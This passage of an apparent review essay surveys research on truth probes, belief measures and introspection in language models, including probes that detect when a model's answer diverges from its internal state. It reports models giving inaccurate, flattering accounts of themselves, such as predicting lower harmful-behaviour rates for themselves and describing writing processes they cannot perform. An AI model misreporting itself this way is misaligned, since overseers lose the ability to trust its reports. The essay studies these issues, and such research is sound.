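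Even if the denials are truthful, they are weak evidence about sentience. Document training can make a model insist on a false result in Kansas even when told to say what it believes. Post-training could likewise make a model believe that it isn't sentient, whether or not that is true. Kaiser and Enderby accept that a truthful model may be wrong about itself, yet they treat the denials and the probe results together as evidence against sentience. Their experiment gives no reason to think that the model's belief about itself depends on whether it is sentient, which this inference requires.

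They plan to apply their probes after the self-referential exercises. If the probes then indicated that a claim to experience was truthful, that would be evidence that the model wasn't just playing along. It wouldn't show whether the exercise had revealed a belief or created one.

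## Internal signs of truth compared with spoken answers

Kaiser and Enderby used a probe to check whether a model's denials of sentience were truthful. This method works only if a probe can reflect a model's beliefs more accurately than the model's answers do. Since 2022, researchers have tested this mostly by comparing probe results with models' answers to questions about the world.

### How to build a truth probe

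Building a truth probe usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label them.
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. They train a classifier to predict the labels from these numbers.
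4. They test it on a subject that was not in the training data. If a probe trained on cities and animals also works on chemical elements, it has probably learned something more general than geography.

A linear classifier multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

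Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training has set the weights to 1.5 and −1 and the constant to −0.5. If the statement about Tripoli produces activations of 2 and 1, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. If the statement about Rome produces 0.5 and 2, the total is 0.75 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.75, which gives p = 0.15. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and this direction is often called a truth direction.

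Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, followed these steps with 6,084 statements on six topics, but their classifier was a small neural network instead of a linear one. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, averaged 71% and ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. For Llama 2 7B, another Meta model, the average was 83%.

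Azaria and Mitchell also asked OPT directly whether the statements were true. Its answers were at most 52% accurate, or about 54% when the prompt included a few labelled examples. The model therefore seemed to contain knowledge that its answers didn't express. They suggest that this can happen because a model writes one token at a time and can't take back what it has written. For example, GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A model might register such an error only once the sentence is complete.

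OPT was bad at answering questions of this kind, which weakens the comparison. Answers close to chance may show only that it couldn't respond properly to the prompt.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn the labelers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by using logic instead of labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite truth values.

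If the probe gives the "yes" version a probability p⁺ and the "no" version p⁻, the training penalty for the pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, this probe, which was trained without labels, was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for their bias towards one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. For GPT-J, the only one of the five with the same basic design as GPT and Llama, the probe trained without labels scored 61.7% and the model's own answers 56.0%.

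In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to see whether the model would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. This is good evidence that a model's activations can still be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when its output has become less reliable.

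However, the penalty is the same if "true" and "false" swap places, so the probe separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used an answer key to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to identify the true group from logic alone.

### When the probe ignores "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds of probe for LLaMA 30B. The probe trained with labels did well on new topics, with 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. On negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, depending on the layer, which is worse than chance. One would expect this if the probe partly ignored the negation and judged whether the earth orbits the sun.

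Adding more training data helped only a little. After training on the original versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, the probe correctly classified about 53–60% of the negated facts. It had learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones.

The probe trained without labels failed in another way. Its accuracy was 50–57%, although its training penalty was close to zero. At the last layer, it gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, so it had learned to detect which sentences contained "not". The penalty is low when the probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 and are both confident, as when a probe gives "The earth is flat" 0.97 and "The earth is not flat" 0.03. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference between the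 sentences, but the adjustment didn't work here.

Levinstein and Herrmann expect that better training data would fix the problem with negation. Their deeper worry is that even a successful probe can turn a model's activations into accurate predictions that don't correspond to anything the model itself relies on. They compare this to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

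The unlabelled probe is also a poor measure of how strongly a model believes something, because training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is. The penalty is 0.16 if the probe gives a pair 0.6 and 0.4, but almost nothing if it gives 0.99 and 0.01.

### Sorting the disagreements

A probe that is more accurate than a model's answers invites the conclusion that the model knows the truth and says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this by comparing the two statement by statement. For each statement, they recorded the probability that the model's answer to a world question gave to the right answer, and the probability that a probe gave to it. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

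- **Confabulation.** Either the model or the probe is uncertain. If the model gives the right answer 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.90, the model's wrong answer is little more than a guess.
- **Deception.** The model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, for example with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95.
- **Heterogeneity.** The model and the probe do well on different statements, so neither simply knows more than the other.

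Liu and colleagues report that confident contradictions were rare on every set of questions except CREAK, a collection of common-sense claims, but they show the shares only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Casper (2023), in a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, said that confabulation and heterogeneity explained much more of the disagreement than these contradictions did.

Most of the probe's advantage seems to come from better calibration. The researchers trained the probe on many examples of the task but questioned the model without training it on any. When they trained the model on the same kind of examples, its answers were usually more accurate than the probe, which undermines the idea that a probe has special access to the truth. In some cases, combining the probe with the model's answers worked better still, so each apparently contains information that the other lacks.

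"Deception" is also a misleading name, and Liu and colleagues caution that even a confident contradiction is not necessarily a lie. A plain factual question gives the model no reason to mislead anyone. The model may give a popular but wrong answer because that answer is common in its training text, while other information in its activations points to the right one. Similarly, a person might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and correct themselves a second later.

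*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) scores a wrong answer as deception only if there is separate evidence that the model tried to mislead. It also scores a reply as deception if it deliberately leaves a false impression, even when every statement in it is true. A truth probe would miss this kind of deception because it would find nothing false in the reply.

### Truth or the model's favourite answer

A probe may detect which answer a model prefers rather than which answer is true. The two are hard to separate because capable models usually prefer the right answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated them in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* by choosing the training examples carefully. They used four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models without post-training, and multiple-choice questions about school science, social bias and safety.

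The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to every answer. They then trained two correctness probes, labelling the right answers as right for both. One was trained on questions where the model strongly preferred the right answer, and the other on questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one. If the probes had found a general sign of truth, both should do well.

On new questions, the probe trained on questions the model got right did better than a simple baseline, while the probe trained on questions the model got wrong did worse. The baseline picks the answer whose words have the highest probability under the model. This pattern held in all twelve combinations of model and subject. The second probe had apparently learned to pick answers with lower probability under the model, which is a bad way to find the truth when the model is usually right.

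Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer the model gave a higher probability. On new science questions, these probes still picked the right answer 70–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50–65% for the baseline.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a probe to check a model's answers. If the probe mostly detects which answer the model favours, it will almost inevitably match what the model says, so a match confirms very little. But a probe's reading can differ from the model's answer. The UnifiedQA probe stayed accurate when misleading examples made the model's answers worse, and Kaiser and Enderby's most reliable probe still indicated disbelief when Qwen3-32B was told to answer "Yes" to everything. A good probe may detect the answer a model would give under ordinary conditions, which would fit all these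 results. Such a probe would be useful for detecting the effects of pressure, and would measure roughly what MASK measures by asking neutral questions.

### Probes and the four standards for belief

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested linear probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The "heads" in the title are attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another.

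Mendozza and Søgaard's results are more encouraging than those of 2023. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well. Pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction (steering) reliably changed what the model did next, which is evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. Training on varied subjects produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly good for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

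*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) supports the finding about use. It found that steering along a truth direction switched a model's true-or-false verdict in almost all cases, except in Qwen. But it complicates the finding about uniformity, because the truth direction shifted when the prompt contained additional context. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore be slightly inaccurate on a statement in the middle of a conversation.

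Steering can also succeed when the direction doesn't represent truth. Yu and colleagues built a steering direction for Gemma 3 4B from the difference between right and wrong answers, so it should have favoured right answers. It did so on questions where the model already preferred the right answer, but it favoured the wrong answer where the model preferred that one. The direction clearly affects what the model says, but its effect looks more like strengthening an existing preference than making the model more truthful. Showing that a model uses an internal representation of truth therefore requires tests on questions it gets wrong.

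### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides something else to compare with a probe. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they worked through multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

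- A probe predicted it from the activations so far. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers trained one that combines information from many tokens.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and decided whether it already indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers could predict the final choice almost from the start, long before the written reasoning indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where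 zero would mean that they improved at the same rate. The two datasets differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer. But not all of the reasoning is performative. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also changed a lot, although the two didn't reliably happen at the same step.

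This probe avoids the problem of human labels because it is trained to predict the model's own final choice. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model believes that choice. If the model were going to lie, an accurate probe would predict the lie. The study also gives some support to simply asking the model. On the easy questions, interrupting it and demanding an answer also revealed its choice early, without access to its activations.

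### Belief dominance

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a trained classifier. It tracks two competing answers while a model reasons. For example, they tell a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it what the capital is.

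The researchers take the activations at one position and layer and insert them into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Paris, they count Paris as present in those activations. They repeat this for many positions and layers. The belief dominance of an answer is the share of them in which it is present:

dominance of Paris = number of activations that yield "Paris" / number tested

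If 90 out of 200 responses are "Paris" and 50 are "New York", the difference is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 in favour of Paris. The table shows the median difference for factual questions under various prompts. Positive numbers mean the true answer was more common than the false one. All the prompts except the first mention the false answer.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
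| Mentions the false answer in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributes the false answer to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tells the model to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The measure changes with the prompts as expected, and it also predicts which answer the model gives. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected activations for the answer a model had not chosen, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67–85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any movement towards that answer, even if the final answer stayed the same.

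"Belief" is a strong word for this, because having Paris in mind is different from believing that Paris is the capital of France. Someone who denies that New York is the capital is also thinking about New York. Averaging over the whole response reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The model also writes about both cities as it reasons, so the measure may partly reflect the text it produces. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with that text to future work.

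They also tested whether models can report this internal state. They sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high, showed a model 30 labelled questions without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new ones. The models labelled factual questions correctly 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that this task doesn't require access to the internal state. They trained a simple classifier on the names in each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. The input included neither the rest of the prompt nor any sign that two answers conflicted.

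| Percentage of labels predicted correctly | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees only two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |

The classifier did at least as well as the models in every case. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relies on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are, because models tend to recall facts about famous things better and are harder to persuade that those facts are false.

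Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated the objection that models were only matching patterns in the text. They injected activations for the false answer without changing the text, and Gemma then rated that answer's dominance as high 47% of the time instead of 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the injected activations affect the model's output. A model that estimates the label from the names will also give a different estimate if someone alters its representation of a name.

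Their criticism succeeds against the claim that models monitor their own beliefs, but it is a weaker objection to using belief dominance as a measure. A classifier that is right about half the time leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the names alone can't explain the effect of changing the source from Reddit to an encyclopedia. Still, anyone who claims that an internal signal reveals a belief should first check how well the text alone predicts that signal.

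### Whether a probe can settle a conflict

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Is X true?" and "No" to "Do you believe X?", and a probe gives X a probability of 0.9. The probe's result does not show that the model believes X or that its answer to the belief question was wrong, because the researchers trained the probe on statements they had labelled true or false. Such a probe is in effect another way of asking "Is X true?", so it will tend to agree with the model's answer to that question.

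This matters most when the model's answer about what it believes might be the better guide. For example, a model may represent a widely accepted claim as false but give the accepted answer when asked whether it is true. Probes have to be trained on uncontroversial statements, because people couldn't reliably label any others, so a probe may have learned to detect "widely accepted" instead of "true". It would then give the claim a high probability and wrongly contradict the model's sincere disbelief.

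Labelling the statements with the model's own answers doesn't help, because the researchers would have to choose between its answers to questions about the world and its answers to questions about its beliefs. Where the two sets of answers agree, probes trained on either set would learn from nearly the same labels. Where they conflict, each probe would tend to match the answers it was trained on.

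False beliefs offer a better test of whether a probe tracks belief. If a model sincerely believes a false claim, a probe for belief should rate it as true even though the researchers labeled it false. Slocum and colleagues also examined their implanted facts with linear probes. The more plausible facts often resembled genuine knowledge, while those that contradicted basic knowledge looked different. Cheang and colleagues' probe had much more trouble with errors based on strong associations than with guesses. Both results suggest that probes respond to what a model has learned and not only to what is true.

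Steering a model's activations could do more to explain a conflict between its answers than reading a probability from those activations. None of these studies asked models "Do you believe X?", but researchers could push the activations along the truth direction for X, then ask again whether X is true and whether the model believes it. If both answers changed, they would depend on the same internal state, and the original mismatch would probably be due to wording or to different thresholds for saying yes. If only the answer about whether X is true changed, the answer about belief must depend on something else, such as a trained disclaimer about having beliefs. The researchers would need to include statements the model gets wrong. They would also need to steer in random directions for comparison, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt an answer.

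## Whether a model's reports draw on its own knowledge

You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access. If a language model has no such advantage over an outside observer, its answer to "Do you believe X?" reveals nothing about the model that the observer couldn't work out, and a researcher might as well ask only "Is X true?"

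Even if a model has privileged access, the belief question might add nothing to the world question. A model that follows Byrne's rule reports whether it believes X by considering whether X is true, so both answers depend on its own information about X. Singh and colleagues distinguish this kind of self-knowledge from a stronger kind, in which a system represents its own internal states as such. A model with the stronger kind might report, for example, that it said "yes" only because the user seemed sure, which the world question alone would not reveal.

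### Comparing a model with its near twin

Testing for privileged access requires a state that researchers can measure without asking the model about it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used the probabilities that models assign to sentences. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without special training.

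Take the sentences "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The researchers measured each model's preference for the first sentence in two ways:

direct preference = ln P(first sentence) − ln P(second sentence)

reported preference = ln P(label of first sentence) − ln P(label of second sentence)

For the reported preference, they labelled the sentences 1 and 2, asked which was better, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". They then swapped the order and averaged the two results to offset any bias toward one label. If a model gives the first sentence eight times the probability of the second, its direct preference is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If the first sentence's label is four times as probable as the second's in one order and twice as probable in the other, the model's reported preference is (ln 4 + ln 2) / 2 ≈ 1.04.

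A correlation between the two preferences wouldn't show privileged access. Any model that has learned English will tend to prefer "are" on both measures, so its reports would also match another model's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's reports match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. The models they compared included versions of OLMo 2, an open model, trained on the same data in different orders.

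The first experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs, and the main analysis kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The models usually chose the grammatical sentence by either method, but the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair (Cohen's kappa was about 0.25). In the second experiment, the models chose between two words to continue a text, such as "base" or "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their". Half of the 4,000 texts were nonsense or random words, which have no right answer, so shared knowledge should have less influence on the models' choices.

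The table shows how strongly the OLMo models' reports correlated with the probabilities of other OLMo models and with their own.

| Material | Other OLMo models' probabilities | Own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs on which models disagreed | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| All sentence pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

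None of the differences is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's reports also predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models.

Comparing a model with a near twin is a very strict test, though. If a model's reports are a noisy reading of its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.135, and a twin's probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.9, then the reports should correlate with the twin's probabilities at 0.135 × 0.9 ≈ 0.12. A difference that small is hard to detect. Unrelated models provide a better check. The published regression implies that their probabilities correlated with the model's at only about 0.2 on the disputed sentence pairs, so under the same assumption the reports should correlate with those probabilities at 0.135 × 0.2 ≈ 0.03. The actual correlation was about 0.10. The reports therefore seem to depend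 mostly on knowledge of English that models share.

The experiments compare answers with probabilities rather than comparing answers to belief questions with answers to world questions. Five of the eight wordings in the grammar experiment asked about English, for instance "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" The other three asked about the model, for instance "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The main analysis averages over all eight, so it can't show whether answers about the model drew on anything that answers about English didn't.

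### Models that learn to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found evidence for privileged access in models trained to predict their own answers. A typical question describes a prompt and asks for a property of the reply the model would give, such as its second letter. If the prompt is "Name a river", a model that would write "Nile" should answer "i", and one that would write "Amazon" should answer "m".

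"Looking Inward" trained Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's replies, then tested how well each could predict Llama's behaviour on new prompts. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, 31.8%. In another test, further training changed a model's behaviour, and its predictions about itself changed to match. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

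The ability was narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. They also did poorly on sycophancy.

One explanation for the successes is self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would write and then reads off the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not that the model would be representing its own states. A model could also use self-simulation to answer "Do you believe X?", by working out how it would answer "Is X true?" and reporting the result. The two answers would match, and both would depend on the model's own information, but a researcher would learn nothing new by asking about belief.

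### How both findings can be true

The two studies differ in training, which may have taught Binder's models a skill that Song's models lacked. They also differ in which outside model makes the predictions. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and probably behave differently, so GPT-4o may have had trouble predicting Llama even if Llama had no special access to itself. A near twin of Llama, trained on the same facts, might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. Llama's reports would then contain information that GPT-4o lacks but a near twin has.

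The right outside model to compare against depends on the purpose. A near twin is the right comparison for testing whether models can observe themselves. But a user who wants to know what Llama would say rarely has a twin to ask, so an advantage over GPT-4o still has some use, whatever its source. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also treats skill at predicting oneself as separate from introspection.

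Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so the experiment doesn't show whether a very similar model's explanation would have helped as much. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond.

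By contrast, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training improved predictions about such edits, but the researchers found no privileged access in a comparison like Binder's. This is consistent with research on whether models can predict their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model judging itself, and Ashuach and colleagues found only a small one, on factual questions.

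Strong models can also be wrong about their own behavior. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models answered no when they were shown the two versions and asked whether the change would affect their answer.

### The dispute over temperature

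In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether a model introspects when it correctly reports its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

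Some fluent self-descriptions don't draw on a model's knowledge of itself. After Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants, its description of the process included having "read the poem aloud several times", which it can't do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

Comșa and Shanahan think that a model's report about its own sampling temperature can pass the test. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". In both cases, the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the report. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations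 and don't claim that such reports are usually accurate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example about body temperature. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever helped to cause the report, but this isn't introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Reading a sentence about elephants fails this requirement because an outsider can do it too.

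They also tested the method on four GPT and Gemini models, which wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence, and none of the judgements was better than guessing.

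Temperature is an unfavourable test case, because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. The model can detect it only through the resulting text, whereas a belief would be a state of the model itself. But the same dispute arises if a model answers "Do you believe X?" by writing down what it thinks about X and then reading that back. Comșa and Shanahan's definition would count this as introspection, but Song and colleagues' would not, because a user could also ask whether X is true and read the answer.

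### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

A model may also describe itself by describing AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests and models from six developers. One set measured, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted their rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

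| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
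| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The leading models in the study showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones.

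In some of the tests, models had few distinctive strengths and weaknesses to report. The same exam subjects are hard for different models, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam results was specific to one model. When models acted as customer service agents, most of the variation was specific to the model, but their self-reports were still poor. These failures are more informative than the ones on exams, although a long interaction is difficult for anyone to predict from its opening.

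Using the word "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user in any subject.

These results concern how often a model does something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model never computes such a rate when it produces a single answer, so there may be nothing for its report to draw on. It can, however, compute the second letter of its next reply when asked. Reporting a belief about one claim is more like predicting that letter than estimating a rate, so generic self-descriptions don't imply that reports of particular beliefs are generic too.

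A disclaimer such as "As an AI, I have no beliefs" may be a generic description of AI models. Researchers could check by asking a model both "Do you believe X?" and "Do AI models generally believe X?" about claims on which models disagree. If both answers predict equally well what the model says when asked whether X is true, its belief report contains nothing specific to that model.

### Accurate reports and their causes

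A report can be accurate by luck. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "introspection" only for reports that are accurate *because* they arise from the process they describe. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing between washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly assigned preferences about five features, such as noise and price, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The training included only choices, never statements of the preferences.

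In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed the assigned preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). By 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could then describe preferences that nobody had stated to it. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose just as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

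They then measured which of the weights added in training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average overlap was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause. The two groups' scores are too close to show reliably whether a single model's reports are accurate, and the preferences belonged to characters, not to the model itself. But the method could be used alongside steering to test whether a model's answers to "Is X true?" and "Do you believe X?" have a common source.

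Researchers have also tried to test directly whether a model has access to its internal states, by inserting a concept into its activations and asking whether it notices anything. Lindsey found that Claude models sometimes did, although the text contained no clue. Singh and colleagues added a comparison in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often said that their activations had been tampered with in this case too, even when told how the two cases differ. They seem to detect something unusual without being able to tell where it came from. A model with the same limitation might notice a conflict about X without knowing whether the conflict comes from its own beliefs or what the user wrote.

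### How a question can change the answer

Even a model with access to its own state could give a misleading report if the question changes that state. This is a version of Gertler's objection that asking may create a belief. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this for emotional states in eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and trained probes for each to measure wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

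After each of the model's responses, the researchers asked it to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now". They then removed the question and the rating before continuing the conversation. This let them compare the probe's reading at the start of the rating with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary response.

The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a question about the length of the previous response, which mentions no feelings, shifted it just as much. The next table shows how closely the ratings followed the probe at different points. Each figure is the number of standard deviations the rating changed when the probe's reading changed by one standard deviation, and the ranges cover the four states.

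| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the next ordinary response | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Where a probe's reading before the question predicted the rating, it explained only 2.0% of the variation on average, compared with 13.6% for readings after the question. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of the state that the question was meant to measure. The later readings may explain more partly because they come from the same activations that produce the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write.

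Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changed its rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user.

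Martorell and Bianchi did not study beliefs, so we can only infer what their results mean for belief reports. A model's mood, if it has one, depends on the conversation, whereas its information about Burundi comes from training and should be harder to disturb. Kumaran and colleagues' evidence also suggests this, since they found signs that models assess an answer before anyone asks how sure they are. Martorell and Bianchi's neutral question shifted the probes as much as the emotional one, so a question about the world might disturb a model's state as much as a question about its beliefs does. Researchers could test this by reading a truth probe before asking anything, putting each question in a separate copy of the conversation, and checking which answer better matches the earlier reading.

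## Whether decisions follow the probabilities a model reports

If someone says a bridge is safe but won't walk across it, you will doubt what they said. A language model's decisions can provide a similar check. A belief should guide what the model does, so its decisions can be used to test its answers to both "Is X true?" and "Do you believe X?"

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to medical diagnosis, as a practical version of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use its beliefs. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a diagnosis, and which one it would make if it had to. They sorted the replies into three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling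 it out and deferring.

### What a choice can add to a probability

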